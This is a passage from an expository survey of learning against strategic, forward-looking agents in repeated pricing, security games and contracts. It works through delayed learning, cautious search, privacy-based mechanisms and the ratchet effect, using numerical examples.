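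Zuo also proves that the seller could get the same revenue by asking the buyer for its value at the start and committing to a schedule of terms for each possible answer. Conversely, a seller using any such schedule could earn at least as much by offering menus instead, without asking the buyer anything. Both results assume that the buyer can leave at any time and that the seller keeps its promises.

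### When the value changes from round to round

An advertiser may value each visitor to a website differently, so Amin and colleagues also study a buyer whose value is drawn anew each round from a distribution that only the buyer knows. The seller now wants to find the price with the highest average revenue, and it learns very little from one refusal.

The algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. The seller first tries every price on a fixed list a set number of times. The seller then charges the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase, whatever the buyer does. In this second part, the buyer has no reason to lie because its answers no longer affect any price.

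While the seller is still trying prices, a buyer can gain by lying, but only if the reward comes soon. With γ = 0.9, a permanent price cut of 0.25 is worth 2.25 if it starts in the next round, 0.87 if it starts in ten rounds and 0.013 if it starts in fifty. Even if a single refusal could secure this cut, a buyer who lost 0.05 by refusing would do so only in the last 37 rounds or so before the seller settled on a price. If the seller tries each price for long enough, these lies make up a small part of its record.

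Haghtalab and colleagues have the best bound for this case, √T + T_γ up to logarithms. They assume that small price changes have small effects on demand and that a single price is clearly best. Kleinberg and Leighton achieved the same √T rate against myopic buyers, so that term comes from the noise in the buyer's values. Over a million rounds with T_γ = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the seller's loss is 1,000 from noise plus 10 from the buyer's patience. In an earlier bound by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, √T + T^(1/4) T_γ, the loss from patience is about 316.

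### Exploring first and then committing

Exploring first and then settling on fixed terms has also been tried in incentive design, where the principal commits to a policy that changes the agent's payoffs, such as a tax or subsidy that depends on what the agent does. Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2025), in *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design*, show that the principal does worse when the agent knows more than it does. In their models, the principal can pay for information or let the agent influence its beliefs, and allowing this influence can help the principal too.

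*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (ICLR 2026) studies a principal who learns from repeated interaction with an agent. The agent's type and both sides' actions can vary continuously. If the agent is myopic, the principal can overcome the information rent by exploring and then committing to a policy based on what it has learned.

The outcome is less clear if the agent looks ahead. The pricing results suggest that patience relative to the length of the game matters here too, but the impossibility result for patient buyers need not carry over, since Albert and colleagues found pricing to be an exception. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) studies a related model in which the principal never sees the agent's rewards. It shows that an agent who knows the principal's rewards and policy can increase its information rent by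 acting as if its own rewards were different. The extra rent is bounded, but the principal in that model cannot prevent the pretence.

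## How can a principal learn without inviting manipulation?

The pricing algorithms that did well against patient buyers reacted slowly to what the buyer did. Haghtalab and colleagues generalize this into a method for repeated games. The principal waits so long before using each observation that an agent who discounts the future has almost nothing to gain by misleading it. The agent then plays nearly its best response in every round, so the principal can use a learning algorithm designed for myopic agents, as long as it tolerates small errors.

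### How long to wait

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's action in round t cannot affect the principal's terms before round t + D. An agent who gives up some payoff in round t to mislead the principal could have played its best response in that round instead and otherwise kept to its plan. The terms in the next D − 1 rounds would be the same either way. From round t + D onwards, the switch could cost the agent at most 1 per round, which in round t is worth

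γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

The agent therefore never gives up more than this amount in any round. To find a delay that brings it down to a small number ε, write T_γ for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Since γ is at most e^(−1/T_γ), the agent's possible gain is at most T_γ e^(−D/T_γ), and this falls to ε when

D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε), rounded up.

The delay grows slightly with greater precision (smaller ε) but sharply with greater patience (higher γ). With γ = 0.9, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the delay from 53 rounds to 70. With ε = 0.05, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 53 rounds to 761.

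In the earlier example, a buyer who valued a good at 0.80 could permanently lower its price from 0.75 to 0.50 by refusing to buy once. Refusing cost the buyer 0.05 and saved it 0.25 in every later round. Suppose instead that the price falls D rounds after the refusal, and the buyer keeps buying at 0.75 until then. With γ = 0.9, the savings are worth 0.25 × 0.9^D/0.1 = 2.5 × 0.9^D. They are worth 0.051 for D = 37 and 0.046 for D = 38, so refusing is no longer profitable once the delay reaches 38 rounds.

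The general formula gives 53 because it allows for a gain of 1 in every later round, while this buyer gains only 0.25. When the seller repeated refused prices, 18 repeats were enough to deter the same buyer, but the seller then lost 18 sales after an honest refusal. With a delay, the seller loses one sale, as long as it can charge a price the buyer will accept while it waits.

### Learning from slightly wrong answers

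Even after a delay of 53 rounds, a buyer may refuse a price less than 0.05 below its value, so the seller has to treat each answer as correct only to within 0.05.

For a buyer with a fixed value, Haghtalab and colleagues use a cautious version of binary search. The seller posts a price at the midpoint of the range that may contain the value and allows for an error of a quarter of the range's width. If the range is 0 to 1, a buyer who accepts 0.50 must have a value of at least 0.25, and one who refuses must have a value of at most 0.75. Each answer removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so narrowing it to a width of 1/10,000 takes 33 offers instead of 14.

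The buyer with a value of 0.80 accepts a price of 0.50, which narrows the range of possible values to 0.25 to 1. The seller next tests a price of 0.625, with a margin of 0.1875. The buyer might refuse this price to appear less interested than it is. The seller would then conclude only that the value is at most 0.8125, which is true.

After each test, the seller posts a price it already knows the buyer will accept, and waits as long as the margin requires. With γ = 0.9, the first two waits last 37 and 40 rounds. The seller knows so little at this stage that the safe price is 0, so it gives the good away in all 77 rounds. Later waits are longer, but by then the safe price is close to the buyer's value.

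### Batches and parallel copies

A principal can delay any learning algorithm by running D copies of it in turn. The first copy plays in rounds 1, D + 1, 2D + 1 and so on, the second in rounds 2, D + 2, 2D + 2 and so on, and each learns only from its own rounds. This multiplies regret by at most D, but it is wasteful because every copy has to learn the same things from the beginning.

The principal often does better to work in batches, looking at new observations only at the end of each batch. It can then run one informative test per batch and play its best current choice in the other rounds, as the seller does with its safe price. Batching alone does not guarantee a delay, because the last round of one batch can affect the first round of the next. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the principal can fix this by alternating between two copies of the batched algorithm, which at most doubles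 its regret.

Haghtalab and colleagues describe this as an information screen, a third party between the principal and the agent that decides when the principal sees what the agent did. They say the principal trades the statistical efficiency of its learning against its ability to induce near-best responses. Random delays or added noise could also serve as screens, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether some screens are better than others.

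The principal has to know γ to choose the delay. If it doesn't, it can run about log T copies of its learning algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where a copy with a delay of d plays every d-th round. Each copy keeps a region that should contain the best choice. The agent may have misled the fast copies, so the principal starts with the slowest copy's region and narrows it using faster copies for as long as all the regions overlap. The result lies inside the region of the fastest copy that is slow enough for this agent. With this method, T_γ multiplies log T in the regret instead of being added to it, and nobody has shown whether this is necessary.

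### Clinch: learning where to put the guards

Delay works best with an algorithm that needs few observations. Haghtalab and colleagues designed one, called Clinch, for security games with n targets. Earlier methods worked out, for each target separately, which defences would lead the attacker to choose it, and needed on the order of n³ observed attacks.

Clinch avoids this by looking for a defence that puts no coverage on targets the attacker wouldn't choose. Exactly one defence of this kind is best for the defender, and it also gives the attacker the lowest payoff. Suppose the attacker picks a target that the defender covers 50% of the time. The best defence leaves the attacker no better off than the current defence does, so it must cover that target at least 50% of the time. Each attack therefore sets a minimum coverage for the target attacked.

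A defender with a single guard can give every target its current minimum probability and divide the rest equally. For example, suppose an attacker gains 4 from target A if it is unguarded, 1 from target B if it is unguarded, and nothing from a guarded target.

| Attack | Coverage of A and B | Attacker's expected gain from A and B | Target attacked | New minimum for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
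| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | A | 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1, 0.75 | A | 0.75, 0 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.5, 0.875 | B | 0.75, 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.8125, 0.1875 | 0.75, 0.8125 | B | 0.75, 0.1875 |

After four attacks, the defender knows it should cover A between 75% and 81.25% of the time. The best coverage is 80%, where both targets are worth 0.8 to the attacker.

With n targets, each attack settles 1/n of the remaining probability, which is halving when n is 2. Reaching an accuracy of δ therefore takes about n log(1/δ) attacks, ignoring smaller factors. No algorithm can do much better, because describing the best defence takes about n log(1/δ) bits and each attack reveals at most log n bits. The full version of Clinch also handles guards who can cover only certain combinations of targets. It tests the centre of the region that remains possible, then removes any wasted coverage at the end.

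A patient attacker who nearly best-responds may pick the wrong target, but only if two targets are almost equally attractive. Clinch allows for this by setting each minimum slightly below the observed coverage. After Clinch finishes, the defender lowers the coverage of the target it most wants the attacker to choose, so that the attacker clearly prefers it.

### Results for four kinds of game

Haghtalab and colleagues apply the method to four kinds of game. The bounds below leave out most logarithms and assume the principal knows γ.

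| Game | How a nearly best response can mislead the principal | Regret at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Security game with n targets | Wrong target when two are almost equal | n(log T + T_γ) |
| Pricing with random values | Answer fits a slightly different value | √T + T_γ |
| Strategic classification with d features | Features differ slightly from the best response | T_γ^(1/4) √d T^(3/4) |
| Any finite game, with m + 1 actions for the principal | Wrong response near a tie | T_γ(√m/V + m³) |

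In the pricing game, the seller rotates through a list of prices and drops those that do badly. The delay makes it keep offering some bad prices for too long, but the rotation spreads these extra offers across the remaining prices, so the delay adds to the regret rather than multiplying it.

In strategic classification, the principal scores people on their features, which they can change by spending effort or money. A long-lived agent might be a tutoring school that prepares one group of students after another for the same exam. The principal runs parallel copies of its learning algorithm. Each copy plays fewer rounds and so has lower regret, and total regret grows only with the fourth root of the delay.

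The bound for finite games is much weaker. V is the volume of a ball that fits inside the set of commitments to which the agent gives the response the principal wants. The principal has to find this set by random sampling. With six actions and a ball of radius 0.05, 1/V is already about 600,000. (The formal theorem has an extra factor of T_γ on the m³ term, which the argument doesn't seem to need.)

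The same reduction works for some agents who are not forward-looking. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* notes that researchers have used it for learning agents that forget the past fairly quickly, since these also end up close to a best response. But many new algorithms still assume exact best responses. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) assumes that followers are myopic and considers this reasonable for online platforms and security games. A principal who wanted to use such an algorithm against patient followers would first have to check that it still works when followers deviate slightly from their best responses.

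### When types and actions are both hidden

In most of these games, the principal sees what the agent does. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) drops this assumption. The agent draws a new private type every round and takes an action that the principal never sees. The agent knows both sides' payoffs and the principal's algorithm. The principal observes only the agent's reported type and its own reward, and does not know how that reward is determined.

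Each round, the principal announces a menu that lists, for every type the agent might report, the probabilities with which the principal will take each of its actions. The agent reports a type, the principal draws its action from the matching entry, and the agent responds. The algorithm has three parts:

1. **Delay.** If payoffs lie between −B and B and a report has no effect on the next ℓ menus, the agent gives up at most 2Bγ^ℓ/(1 − γ) by lying. To create the delay, the principal either repeats the same menu or offers a dummy menu in which every report leads to the same probabilities.
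2. **Estimating the agent's preferences.** A type's choice from a menu stays the same if all its payoffs are doubled or increased by 1. Only the relative sizes matter, so the principal can represent each type as a direction.
3. **Cautious exploration.** The principal considers only menus under which honest reporting would be clearly best for all the preferences that its estimates still allow. Among these, it picks the menu with the highest reward that its data make plausible.

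Suppose the principal has three actions, so that directions are points on a circle, and there are two types. The principal offers a menu whose two entries point in opposite directions, and each type picks the entry closer to its own direction. If the agent reports the same entry in every round for many rounds, both types lie in that half of the circle. The principal then offers entries pointing to the two quarters of this half. If it gets reports for both, there is one type in each quarter, and it can keep halving each quarter separately. It never learns which type the agent calls type 1, but it doesn't need to. With more actions, each direction has several angles. The principal estimates these one at a time, then matches the angles that belong to the same type.

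Wu and colleagues prove that the principal's regret is of order √T (log T)³, measured against the best menu for a myopic agent. Apart from the logarithms, this matches the rate for pricing with random values. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier rates for learning general contracts to the extra information in the agent's reports.

However, the result describes very long games. The bound would take about 24 million rounds to fall below one unit per round even if its constant factor were 1, and the actual constant grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In a game of 17.5 million rounds, the principal would use about 3 million of them to estimate preferences and then change its menu only 100,000 times.

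The principal can run the algorithm without knowing γ, because the algorithm's delay, about (log T)², becomes long enough for any agent as T grows. With γ = 0.99 and payoffs between −1 and 1, a delay of 986 rounds is needed to ensure that the agent loses less than 0.01 by lying. The algorithm's delay reaches that length only in games of more than ten trillion rounds.

### Contracts with a trial period

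Some relationships have only two stages, so there is no time for delay or repeated tests. *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents* (Dahleh, Horel and Niazi, 2024) gives the example of an insurer who monitors a driver for a while and then sets a premium. The driver may be unusually careful during monitoring and less careful once the premium is fixed.

In a simple case of their model, the driver chooses a level of care a, receives a reward of u per unit of care and bears a cost of θa²/2. The type θ measures how hard it is for the driver to be careful. The driver's best choice is u/θ, which leaves the driver with u²/(2θ) after the cost. The insurer announces at the start how the second-stage reward will depend on first-stage care, and it does not observe care in the second stage.

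A driver with θ = 1 and a first-stage reward of 1 would honestly choose a care level of 1. Suppose the second-stage reward is 0.9 plus a tenth of the care shown in the first stage. Raising the level to 1.1 then lowers the driver's first-stage payoff by 0.005 and raises the second-stage payoff by about 0.010. Making the second-stage reward depend less on first-stage care reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because a small enough exaggeration still gains the driver more than it loses, as in the example of the shared job. Dahleh and colleagues prove that if θ can be any positive number, only a constant second-stage reward makes every driver honest, so the insurer learns each driver's type but cannot use it to set that reward.

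The insurer can do better if there are only a few types, because imitating another type then requires a big change in behaviour. Suppose θ is either 1 or 2, and the insurer pays a higher second-stage reward to drivers who reached a level of 1. A driver with θ = 2 would honestly choose 0.5 and earn 0.25 in the first stage. Reaching 1 instead would reduce those earnings to zero, a loss of 0.25. If the second-stage reward rises from 1 to 1.4, this driver would gain only 0.24 by imitating, so they stay honest. The insurer could raise the reward to about 1.41 before imitation became worthwhile.

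If the insurer can also observe care in the second stage, it can check whether a driver's behaviour in both stages fits the same type. Almost any smooth reward schedule can then induce honesty, provided the insurer punishes inconsistent behaviour and adjusts the payments of consistent drivers. Without that adjustment, a driver could imitate the same false type in both stages.

Dahleh and colleagues show that only an infinite penalty always prevents inconsistency. In their model θ has no upper limit, so for any finite penalty, some driver would rather accept it than be consistent. If θ were bounded, a finite penalty would be enough. An infinite penalty would also be hard to defend in practice, because an honest driver may be inconsistent during a bad week.

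### Limiting the influence of one report

A principal who deals with many agents can use their reports immediately if no single report has much effect on the outcome. Differential privacy, a concept from data protection, makes this precise. An algorithm is η-differentially private if changing one entry in its data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^η, which is a change of about 1% when η = 0.01.

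Huang, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, apply techniques from this field to repeated sales. They start with a seller who charges 0.50 on the first day and, on each later day, the price that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. A bidder whose value is below today's price loses nothing by bidding even lower, and one who wants to buy can bid exactly today's price. The price may therefore sink towards 0.

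The algorithm makes lying more expensive and less useful. With a small probability α, the seller picks the day's price at random from a list of prices spaced α apart. A bidder who bids more than 2α away from their true value then loses at least α³/2 on average, because the random price may fall between the bid and the value. On other days, the seller adds noise to the total each price has earned so far and chooses the price with the highest result.

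The noise has to hide any single bid, and a bid normally enters every later total. The seller therefore adds up the bids in blocks. The total for the first 14 days, for instance, combines the blocks for days 1–8, 9–12 and 13–14. Each bid enters only about log T blocks, so the seller can add much less noise.

Privacy alone is not enough to prevent manipulation, because a bidder who lies today may also bid differently tomorrow. Huang and colleagues address this by treating all later play as a calculation based on the noisy totals, which requires that bidders see only their own results. Regret over T rounds is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the bidders' patience or how often they return. If no bidder comes more than ten times, the game must last on the order of 1.6 million rounds for the seller's loss to fall to about 0.05 per round.

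The method works if bidders are impatient, or if they are perfectly patient but each takes part in only a small fraction of the rounds. A delay offers no guarantee in the second case, because its effect depends on bidders discounting the future.

Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, extend the idea beyond auctions, including to problems without payments. For example, a planner may ask residents where they live to decide where to build facilities. Each round, the planner chooses randomly between two procedures. One comes from multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm that reacts only slightly to any single report. The other punishes false reports, and the planner uses it often enough to cancel any gain an agent could get by influencing later rounds.

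Huh and Kandasamy prove that honesty is a Nash equilibrium even if all past reports are public, whereas Huang and colleagues obtain only bids close to the truth. The proof works backwards from the last round, where honesty is best because there is no future to influence. In earlier rounds, if everyone will be honest from the next round on, an agent can gain only a little by lying now, and the punishment outweighs that gain. Huh and Kandasamy's regret bound is of order T^((1+h)/2), where T is the number of rounds and h, which runs from 0 to just below 1, measures how far ahead agents look. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 1,000 for h = 0 and about 32,000 for h = 1/2.

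### The price of reacting slowly

A principal who delays its reactions can run few tests. If γ is 0.99 and each test requires a wait of 761 rounds, a game of 1,000 rounds has time for only one. But the delay also helps the principal, because the agent has to treat the current terms as fixed, which in effect makes the principal the leader.

Delay also works only if the agent is at least as impatient as the principal thinks. The bound γ^D/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1, which is consistent with the loss that no seller can avoid against a patient buyer. Even a small misjudgement can make delay fail. If a seller expects γ = 0.9 and waits 53 rounds, a buyer with γ = 0.95 still gains 0.33 from the false refusal and loses only 0.05.

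The principal must also commit to ignoring fresh data, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. Once the buyer has refused 0.75, the seller wants to use that evidence immediately. Suppose the seller has promised to wait 53 rounds. If a buyer with γ = 0.9 thinks there is even a 2% chance that the seller will cut the price in the next round, the refusal is worthwhile. A third party could remove the temptation by holding back the data, but this is difficult to arrange in a shop, where the seller sees at once whether it has made a sale.

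## What if the principal cannot commit to how it will use what it learns?

Delays, menus and trial periods work only if the principal keeps a promise not to use some of what it learns, and many principals can't make that promise credible. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, point out that one government cannot bind the next and that an employer often cannot describe future tasks in a contract. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, add that a principal may also learn about the agent from other sources, and a binding plan would have to cover everything the principal might find out.

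If performing well now leads to harder terms later, able agents have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. Freixas and colleagues had in mind factories in planned economies, which underproduced to avoid higher targets, but also mention the fast typist who ends up overloaded with work.

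### A firm that keeps its word

Suppose a firm hires a worker to pack crates in two periods. The first crate is worth 9.5 to the firm and each further crate is worth 1 less than the one before, so q crates are worth 10q − q²/2. Packing a crate costs an efficient worker 2 and an inefficient worker 4. The worker knows which type they are, but the firm considers the two equally likely. If the firm knew the type, it would ask an efficient worker for 8 crates, pay 16 and keep 32. It would ask an inefficient worker for 6 crates, pay 24 and keep 18.

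In a single period, a firm that doesn't know the worker's type does best by offering a choice between 8 crates for 24 and 4 crates for 16. The efficient worker gains 8 from either job, so is willing to do the larger one. The inefficient worker gains 0 from the smaller job and would lose 8 on the larger. The firm earns 24 from the efficient worker and 16 from the inefficient one, or 20 on average. It asks the inefficient worker for only 4 crates because every crate in the smaller job adds 2 to the efficient worker's information rent.

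Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship*, study a regulator who can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. If the agent's cost never changes, such a principal does best to offer the optimal one-period menu in every period, because any two-period plan reduces to a single-period one, as in repeated pricing. The crate firm then earns 20 + 20γ, where γ is the weight on the second period.

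Once the worker has chosen a job, the firm would like to break its promise, whichever type the worker is. It could cut the efficient worker's pay for 8 crates from 24 to 16, or have the inefficient worker pack 6 crates for 24 instead of 4 for 16. Committing in advance to make neither change keeps the efficient worker's rent down to 8 per period.

### The price of an honest answer

Without commitment, if a worker packs 8 crates in the first period, the firm will offer only 16 for 8 crates in the second, which leaves the worker no rent. If an efficient worker packs 4 crates instead, the worker earns a rent of 8 and the firm believes the worker is inefficient. The firm then offers 24 for 6 crates in the second period, which gives the worker a rent of 12. An efficient worker will therefore pack 8 crates in the first period only if doing so earns a rent of at least 8 + 12γ, so the firm has to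 pay 24 + 12γ for them.

With γ = 0.5, the pay is 30. Packing 8 crates costs the inefficient worker 32, so this worker still prefers the smaller job. With γ = 0.9, the pay rises to 34.8. The inefficient worker can now pack 8 crates, gain 2.8 and quit before the firm asks for another 8 at a price of 16. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". In this example, it becomes profitable when γ exceeds 2/3.

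The firm can still tell the workers apart if it makes the two jobs more different. Let the larger job be q_E crates for a payment x_E, and the smaller one q_I crates for x_I. Two conditions must hold:

- The efficient worker prefers the larger job: x_E − 2q_E ≥ x_I − 2q_I + 12γ.
- The inefficient worker prefers the smaller job, even with the option to quit afterwards: x_I − 4q_I ≥ x_E − 4q_E.

Adding them gives q_E − q_I ≥ 6γ. The original jobs differ by 4 crates, so they satisfy this only if γ ≤ 2/3. For larger γ, the firm has to ask the efficient worker for too many crates and the inefficient worker for too few. Alternatively, it can pool the workers by offering everyone 6 crates for 24 in the first period. It then learns nothing and offers the one-period menu in the second.

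| γ | Crates in the larger and smaller job | Pay for the larger job | Firm's total if it separates | Firm's total if it pools | Firm's total with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4 | 30 | 29.5 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 8.7, 3.3 | 34.8 | 36.9 | 36 | 38 |
| 1 | 9, 3 | 36 | 38.5 | 38 | 40 |
| 2 | 12, 0 | 48 | 50 | 58 | 60 |

A weight above 1 means the second period matters more than the first, for instance because it lasts longer. Pooling does better than separation once γ exceeds 10/9. By γ = 2, separation requires a larger job of 12 crates, although the last two have negative value to the firm.

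A worker can be better off when the firm cannot commit. With γ = 0.5, the efficient worker gets 14 in total if the firm separates the types without commitment, compared with 12 from a firm that commits.

### When the efficient worker mixes

In a third kind of equilibrium, between separating and pooling, the efficient worker reveals their type only some of the time. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the firm offers 4 crates for 16, or 8 crates for 24 plus a bonus. The efficient worker loses the bonus by choosing the smaller job, and their gain in the second period depends on what the firm then believes about their type.

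| Bonus | Kind of equilibrium | How often the efficient worker packs 4 crates | Firm's belief, after 4 crates, that the worker is efficient | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | Pooling | Always | 1/2 | 26 |
| 5 | Semi-separating | Half the time | 1/3 | 27.9 |
| 6 | Separating | Never | 0 | 29.5 |

In the middle row, half of the efficient workers and all of the inefficient ones pack 4 crates, so by Bayes' rule a worker who packs 4 is efficient with probability 1/3. Given that belief, the firm's best menu requires 5 crates from an inefficient worker and leaves an efficient one a rent of 10. Discounted by half, this rent equals the lost bonus of 5, so an efficient worker is willing to mix between concealing and revealing its type. If fewer efficient workers concealed their type, the firm would be more confident that a small output meant high costs and would offer better terms,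 which would make concealment more attractive.

Freixas and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for two types and two periods. In most of their analysis, a planner pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and each first-period bonus leads to exactly one of the three outcomes. If a higher bonus makes concealment more expensive, as it does with quadratic costs, the planner sets the first-period bonus at least as high as it would in a one-period relationship. Sometimes the planner offers terms that the inefficient firm refuses, even though it would want both types to produce in a one-period relationship. An efficient firm can then hide only by producing nothing.

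### Why many types cannot all reveal themselves

With only two types, separation is expensive but possible. Laffont and Tirole show that full separation is impossible when types vary continuously. In their model, a regulator reimburses a firm's costs and adds a payment that depends on those costs. The firm can lower its costs through effort that the regulator cannot see. No first-period payment scheme has an equilibrium in which every type reveals itself, because a firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one gains more later than it loses now, as in the example of the shared job.

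In the crate example, the problem grows quickly with the number of types. If two workers' costs differ by a small amount d, the two conditions above combine into d(q_E − q_I) ≥ γdq*, where q* is the number of crates the firm would ask of the less efficient worker in the second period. Because d cancels, the outputs of neighbouring types must differ by at least γq* crates, however similar their costs are. With eleven types, whose costs are 2, 2.2, 2.4 and so on up to 4, and γ = 0.5, the most efficient worker would have to pack at least 34.5 crates more than the least efficient, although the firm never wants more than 8 from anyone.

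The regulator can instead let groups of similar types choose the same cost level. Laffont and Tirole find that if the range of possible types is small, the regulator can hardly improve on a single cost target for everyone, except perhaps through very complicated schemes that still group together types that are far apart. Under a single target, efficient firms put in little effort, while the least efficient may work harder than they would if the regulator knew their type.

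Stronger incentives don't solve the problem of a principal who can't commit. According to *The Curse of Long Horizons*, Gibbons showed that Lazear had implicitly assumed long-term commitment when he argued that high piece rates could overcome the ratchet effect without losing efficiency.

 As *The Curse of Long Horizons* (2020) also notes, a firm without that commitment cannot get efficient effort from its more productive workers.

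### Partial promises

Some principals can make limited promises. In *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, the regulator promises the regulated firm a nonnegative profit given the type that firm has revealed, and the regulated firm agrees not to quit. Under the same terms in the crate example with γ = 0.9, an inefficient worker who took 34.8 for 8 crates would then have to pack another 8 for 16. The worker's gain of 2.8 would turn into a loss of 11.6, so the firm could separate the workers without distorting the jobs.

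A firm might also sign a two-period contract that it can change only with the worker's consent. It could pay 24 for 8 crates in the first period and promise 28 for another 8 in the second. An inefficient worker would lose money in both periods, so they would have no reason to take the first payment and then quit. Most of the efficient worker's rent now comes later, but it still totals 8 + 12γ, because the firm and an apparently inefficient worker would still agree to raise output from 4 crates to 6 in the second period.

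### Relationships with no fixed end

*Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a firm that offers a new one-period menu in every round. A worker who rejects the whole menu leaves for good. In the crate example, an efficient worker who passes for inefficient now gains 12 in every later round, which is worth 108 when γ = 0.9. To separate the types, the firm would have to pay 132 for the first 8 crates, but an inefficient worker could pack those crates, take the money and leave 100 better off. If nobody can pack more than 10 crates a round, the firm cannot fully separate the types and keep both employed once γ exceeds 0.625.

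Impatient workers are easier to screen. In the equilibrium that Gerardi and Maestri construct for low γ, the firm either hires only efficient workers or offers two jobs in each round until it learns the worker's type. An efficient worker may randomize between the two jobs for a while, but the firm learns the type within a limited number of rounds.

As γ approaches 1, only two outcomes remain, and which one occurs depends on the firm's initial belief. Hiring only efficient workers earns the firm 32 per efficient worker, while offering a job that everyone accepts earns 18 per worker. The two are equally profitable if the probability that a worker is efficient is 18/32, or 56.25%. Below that, the firm offers 6 crates for 24 in every round and never learns anything. Above it, the firm offers 8 crates for 16 and the inefficient worker leaves almost at once. Gerardi and Maestri prove that no equilibrium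 with more gradual screening exists in this limit.

A firm that could commit would turn away inefficient workers only if the chance that a worker is efficient were above 75%. When the chance is between the two figures, inefficient workers lose the job because the firm can't keep a promise to efficient ones.

The result changes if a worker can refuse an offer without ending the relationship. A worker whom the firm knows to be efficient can then turn down low pay and expect better offers later. Gerardi and Maestri construct equilibria in which a worker who accepts a bad offer gets poor terms from then on, which makes the refusal credible. With enough patience, the firm can come close to the payoff it would get if it could commit, although many other outcomes are possible.

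### When other agents are watching

A single worker can do little to punish a firm for breaking its word. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study a firm with a very large number of workers who can all see how it treats the others. If the firm breaks a promise to one worker, those who have not yet revealed their type never will. The firm may therefore keep its promises so that it can learn the remaining workers' types.

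In the best arrangement of this kind, some efficient workers reveal themselves in every round, and eventually all of them do. Each then goes through a reward phase and then an exploitation phase. In the reward phase, the worker packs many crates for pay that would just cover an inefficient worker's costs, so an inefficient worker gains nothing by claiming to be efficient and then leaving. In the exploitation phase, the pay covers only the worker's own costs. The firm pays the rent as early as it can, since it is less tempted to break promises it has mostly kept.

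To see when the firm keeps its word, suppose that γ = 0.99 and that a crate costs an inefficient worker 6 instead of 4. An efficient worker who passes for inefficient packs 4 crates for 24 and gets 16 in every round. A reward phase of 8 crates for 48 brings 32 a round, so it must last 69 rounds to be worth as much as hiding forever. If equally many workers reveal themselves in each round, the firm compares two amounts, here expressed per newly revealed worker:

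- If it keeps its promises for one more round, it gives up 32 on each of the 69 earlier groups still in their reward phase, a total of 2,208.
- In return, a new group reveals itself. From the next round on, the firm could earn 32 instead of 8 from each of these workers. The extra 24 a round is worth 24 × 99 = 2,376.

The firm therefore keeps its promises. With the original cost of 4, the information would be worth only 14 × 99 = 1,386, while keeping the promises would cost about 2,000 even with the best choice of reward. The firm would break them, and nobody would reveal anything. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that for very patient players this comparison determines whether the firm keeps its promises, as long as efficient workers are not too common. In the example with a cost of 6, they must make up less than a quarter of the workforce.

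The argument also depends on the firm always having more to learn. Suppose it has a fixed group of a hundred workers. Once the last of them has revealed their type, the firm would exploit everyone, because it would have no new information to lose by doing so. The last worker therefore stays silent. The one before would then be the last to reveal anything, so they stay silent too, and so on back through the group. Ekmekci and colleagues find that with sufficiently patient players the result is pooling, where workers act the same way whatever their type. Regular turnover can prevent this, because new workers keep arriving with types the firm doesn't know.

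### What the firm has to know and believe

The ratchet effect doesn't depend on Bayesian reasoning. If a manager sets each year's target at last year's output, able workers have the same reason to hold back, even though the manager forms no belief about their types. Freixas and colleagues note that Weitzman had already found the effect under a fixed rule for revising targets.

The semi-separating equilibrium depends on how the firm interprets a small output. The efficient worker was willing to mix at a bonus of 5 because the firm's belief that the worker was efficient fell to exactly 1/3. If the firm instead took every small output as proof of inefficiency, it would offer 6 crates for 24 in the second period. Concealment would then be worth 6, which is more than the bonus, so the efficient worker would always conceal.

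The firm also has to know which types are possible. It can cut the efficient worker's pay to exactly 16 because it knows that the cost per crate is either 2 or 4. If it thought the cost might be as high as 2.5 even after seeing 8 crates, it would have to pay 20 to be sure of keeping the worker. A worker with a cost of 2 would then keep 4 in the second period, so the extra first-period pay needed for an honest answer would fall from 12γ to 8γ. Learning the worker's type may therefore cost less for a firm that is less sure which types are possible.

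In the long-run results, a small error in the firm's initial belief can change which workers it keeps and lower its earnings. If half of all workers are efficient but a very patient firm thinks 60% are, it turns the inefficient ones away and earns 16 a round on average, when it could have earned 18 by keeping everyone.

All these models also assume that agents know their own type from the start. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with the manager in a model by Holmström. The manager is as unsure of their own ability as everyone else, and their future pay depends on competing employers. The manager works harder to look able, while an agent who faces a single principal may try to look less able.

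## Who leads when both sides keep adapting?

A principal that can't make a binding promise may still lead if it is slow to change its terms. Suppose a lender revises its scoring rule once a year, while applicants adjust their finances every month. By the time the lender acts again, the applicants have responded to the current rule, so in practice the lender moves first. If the lender retrained its rule every night, the applicants would move first.

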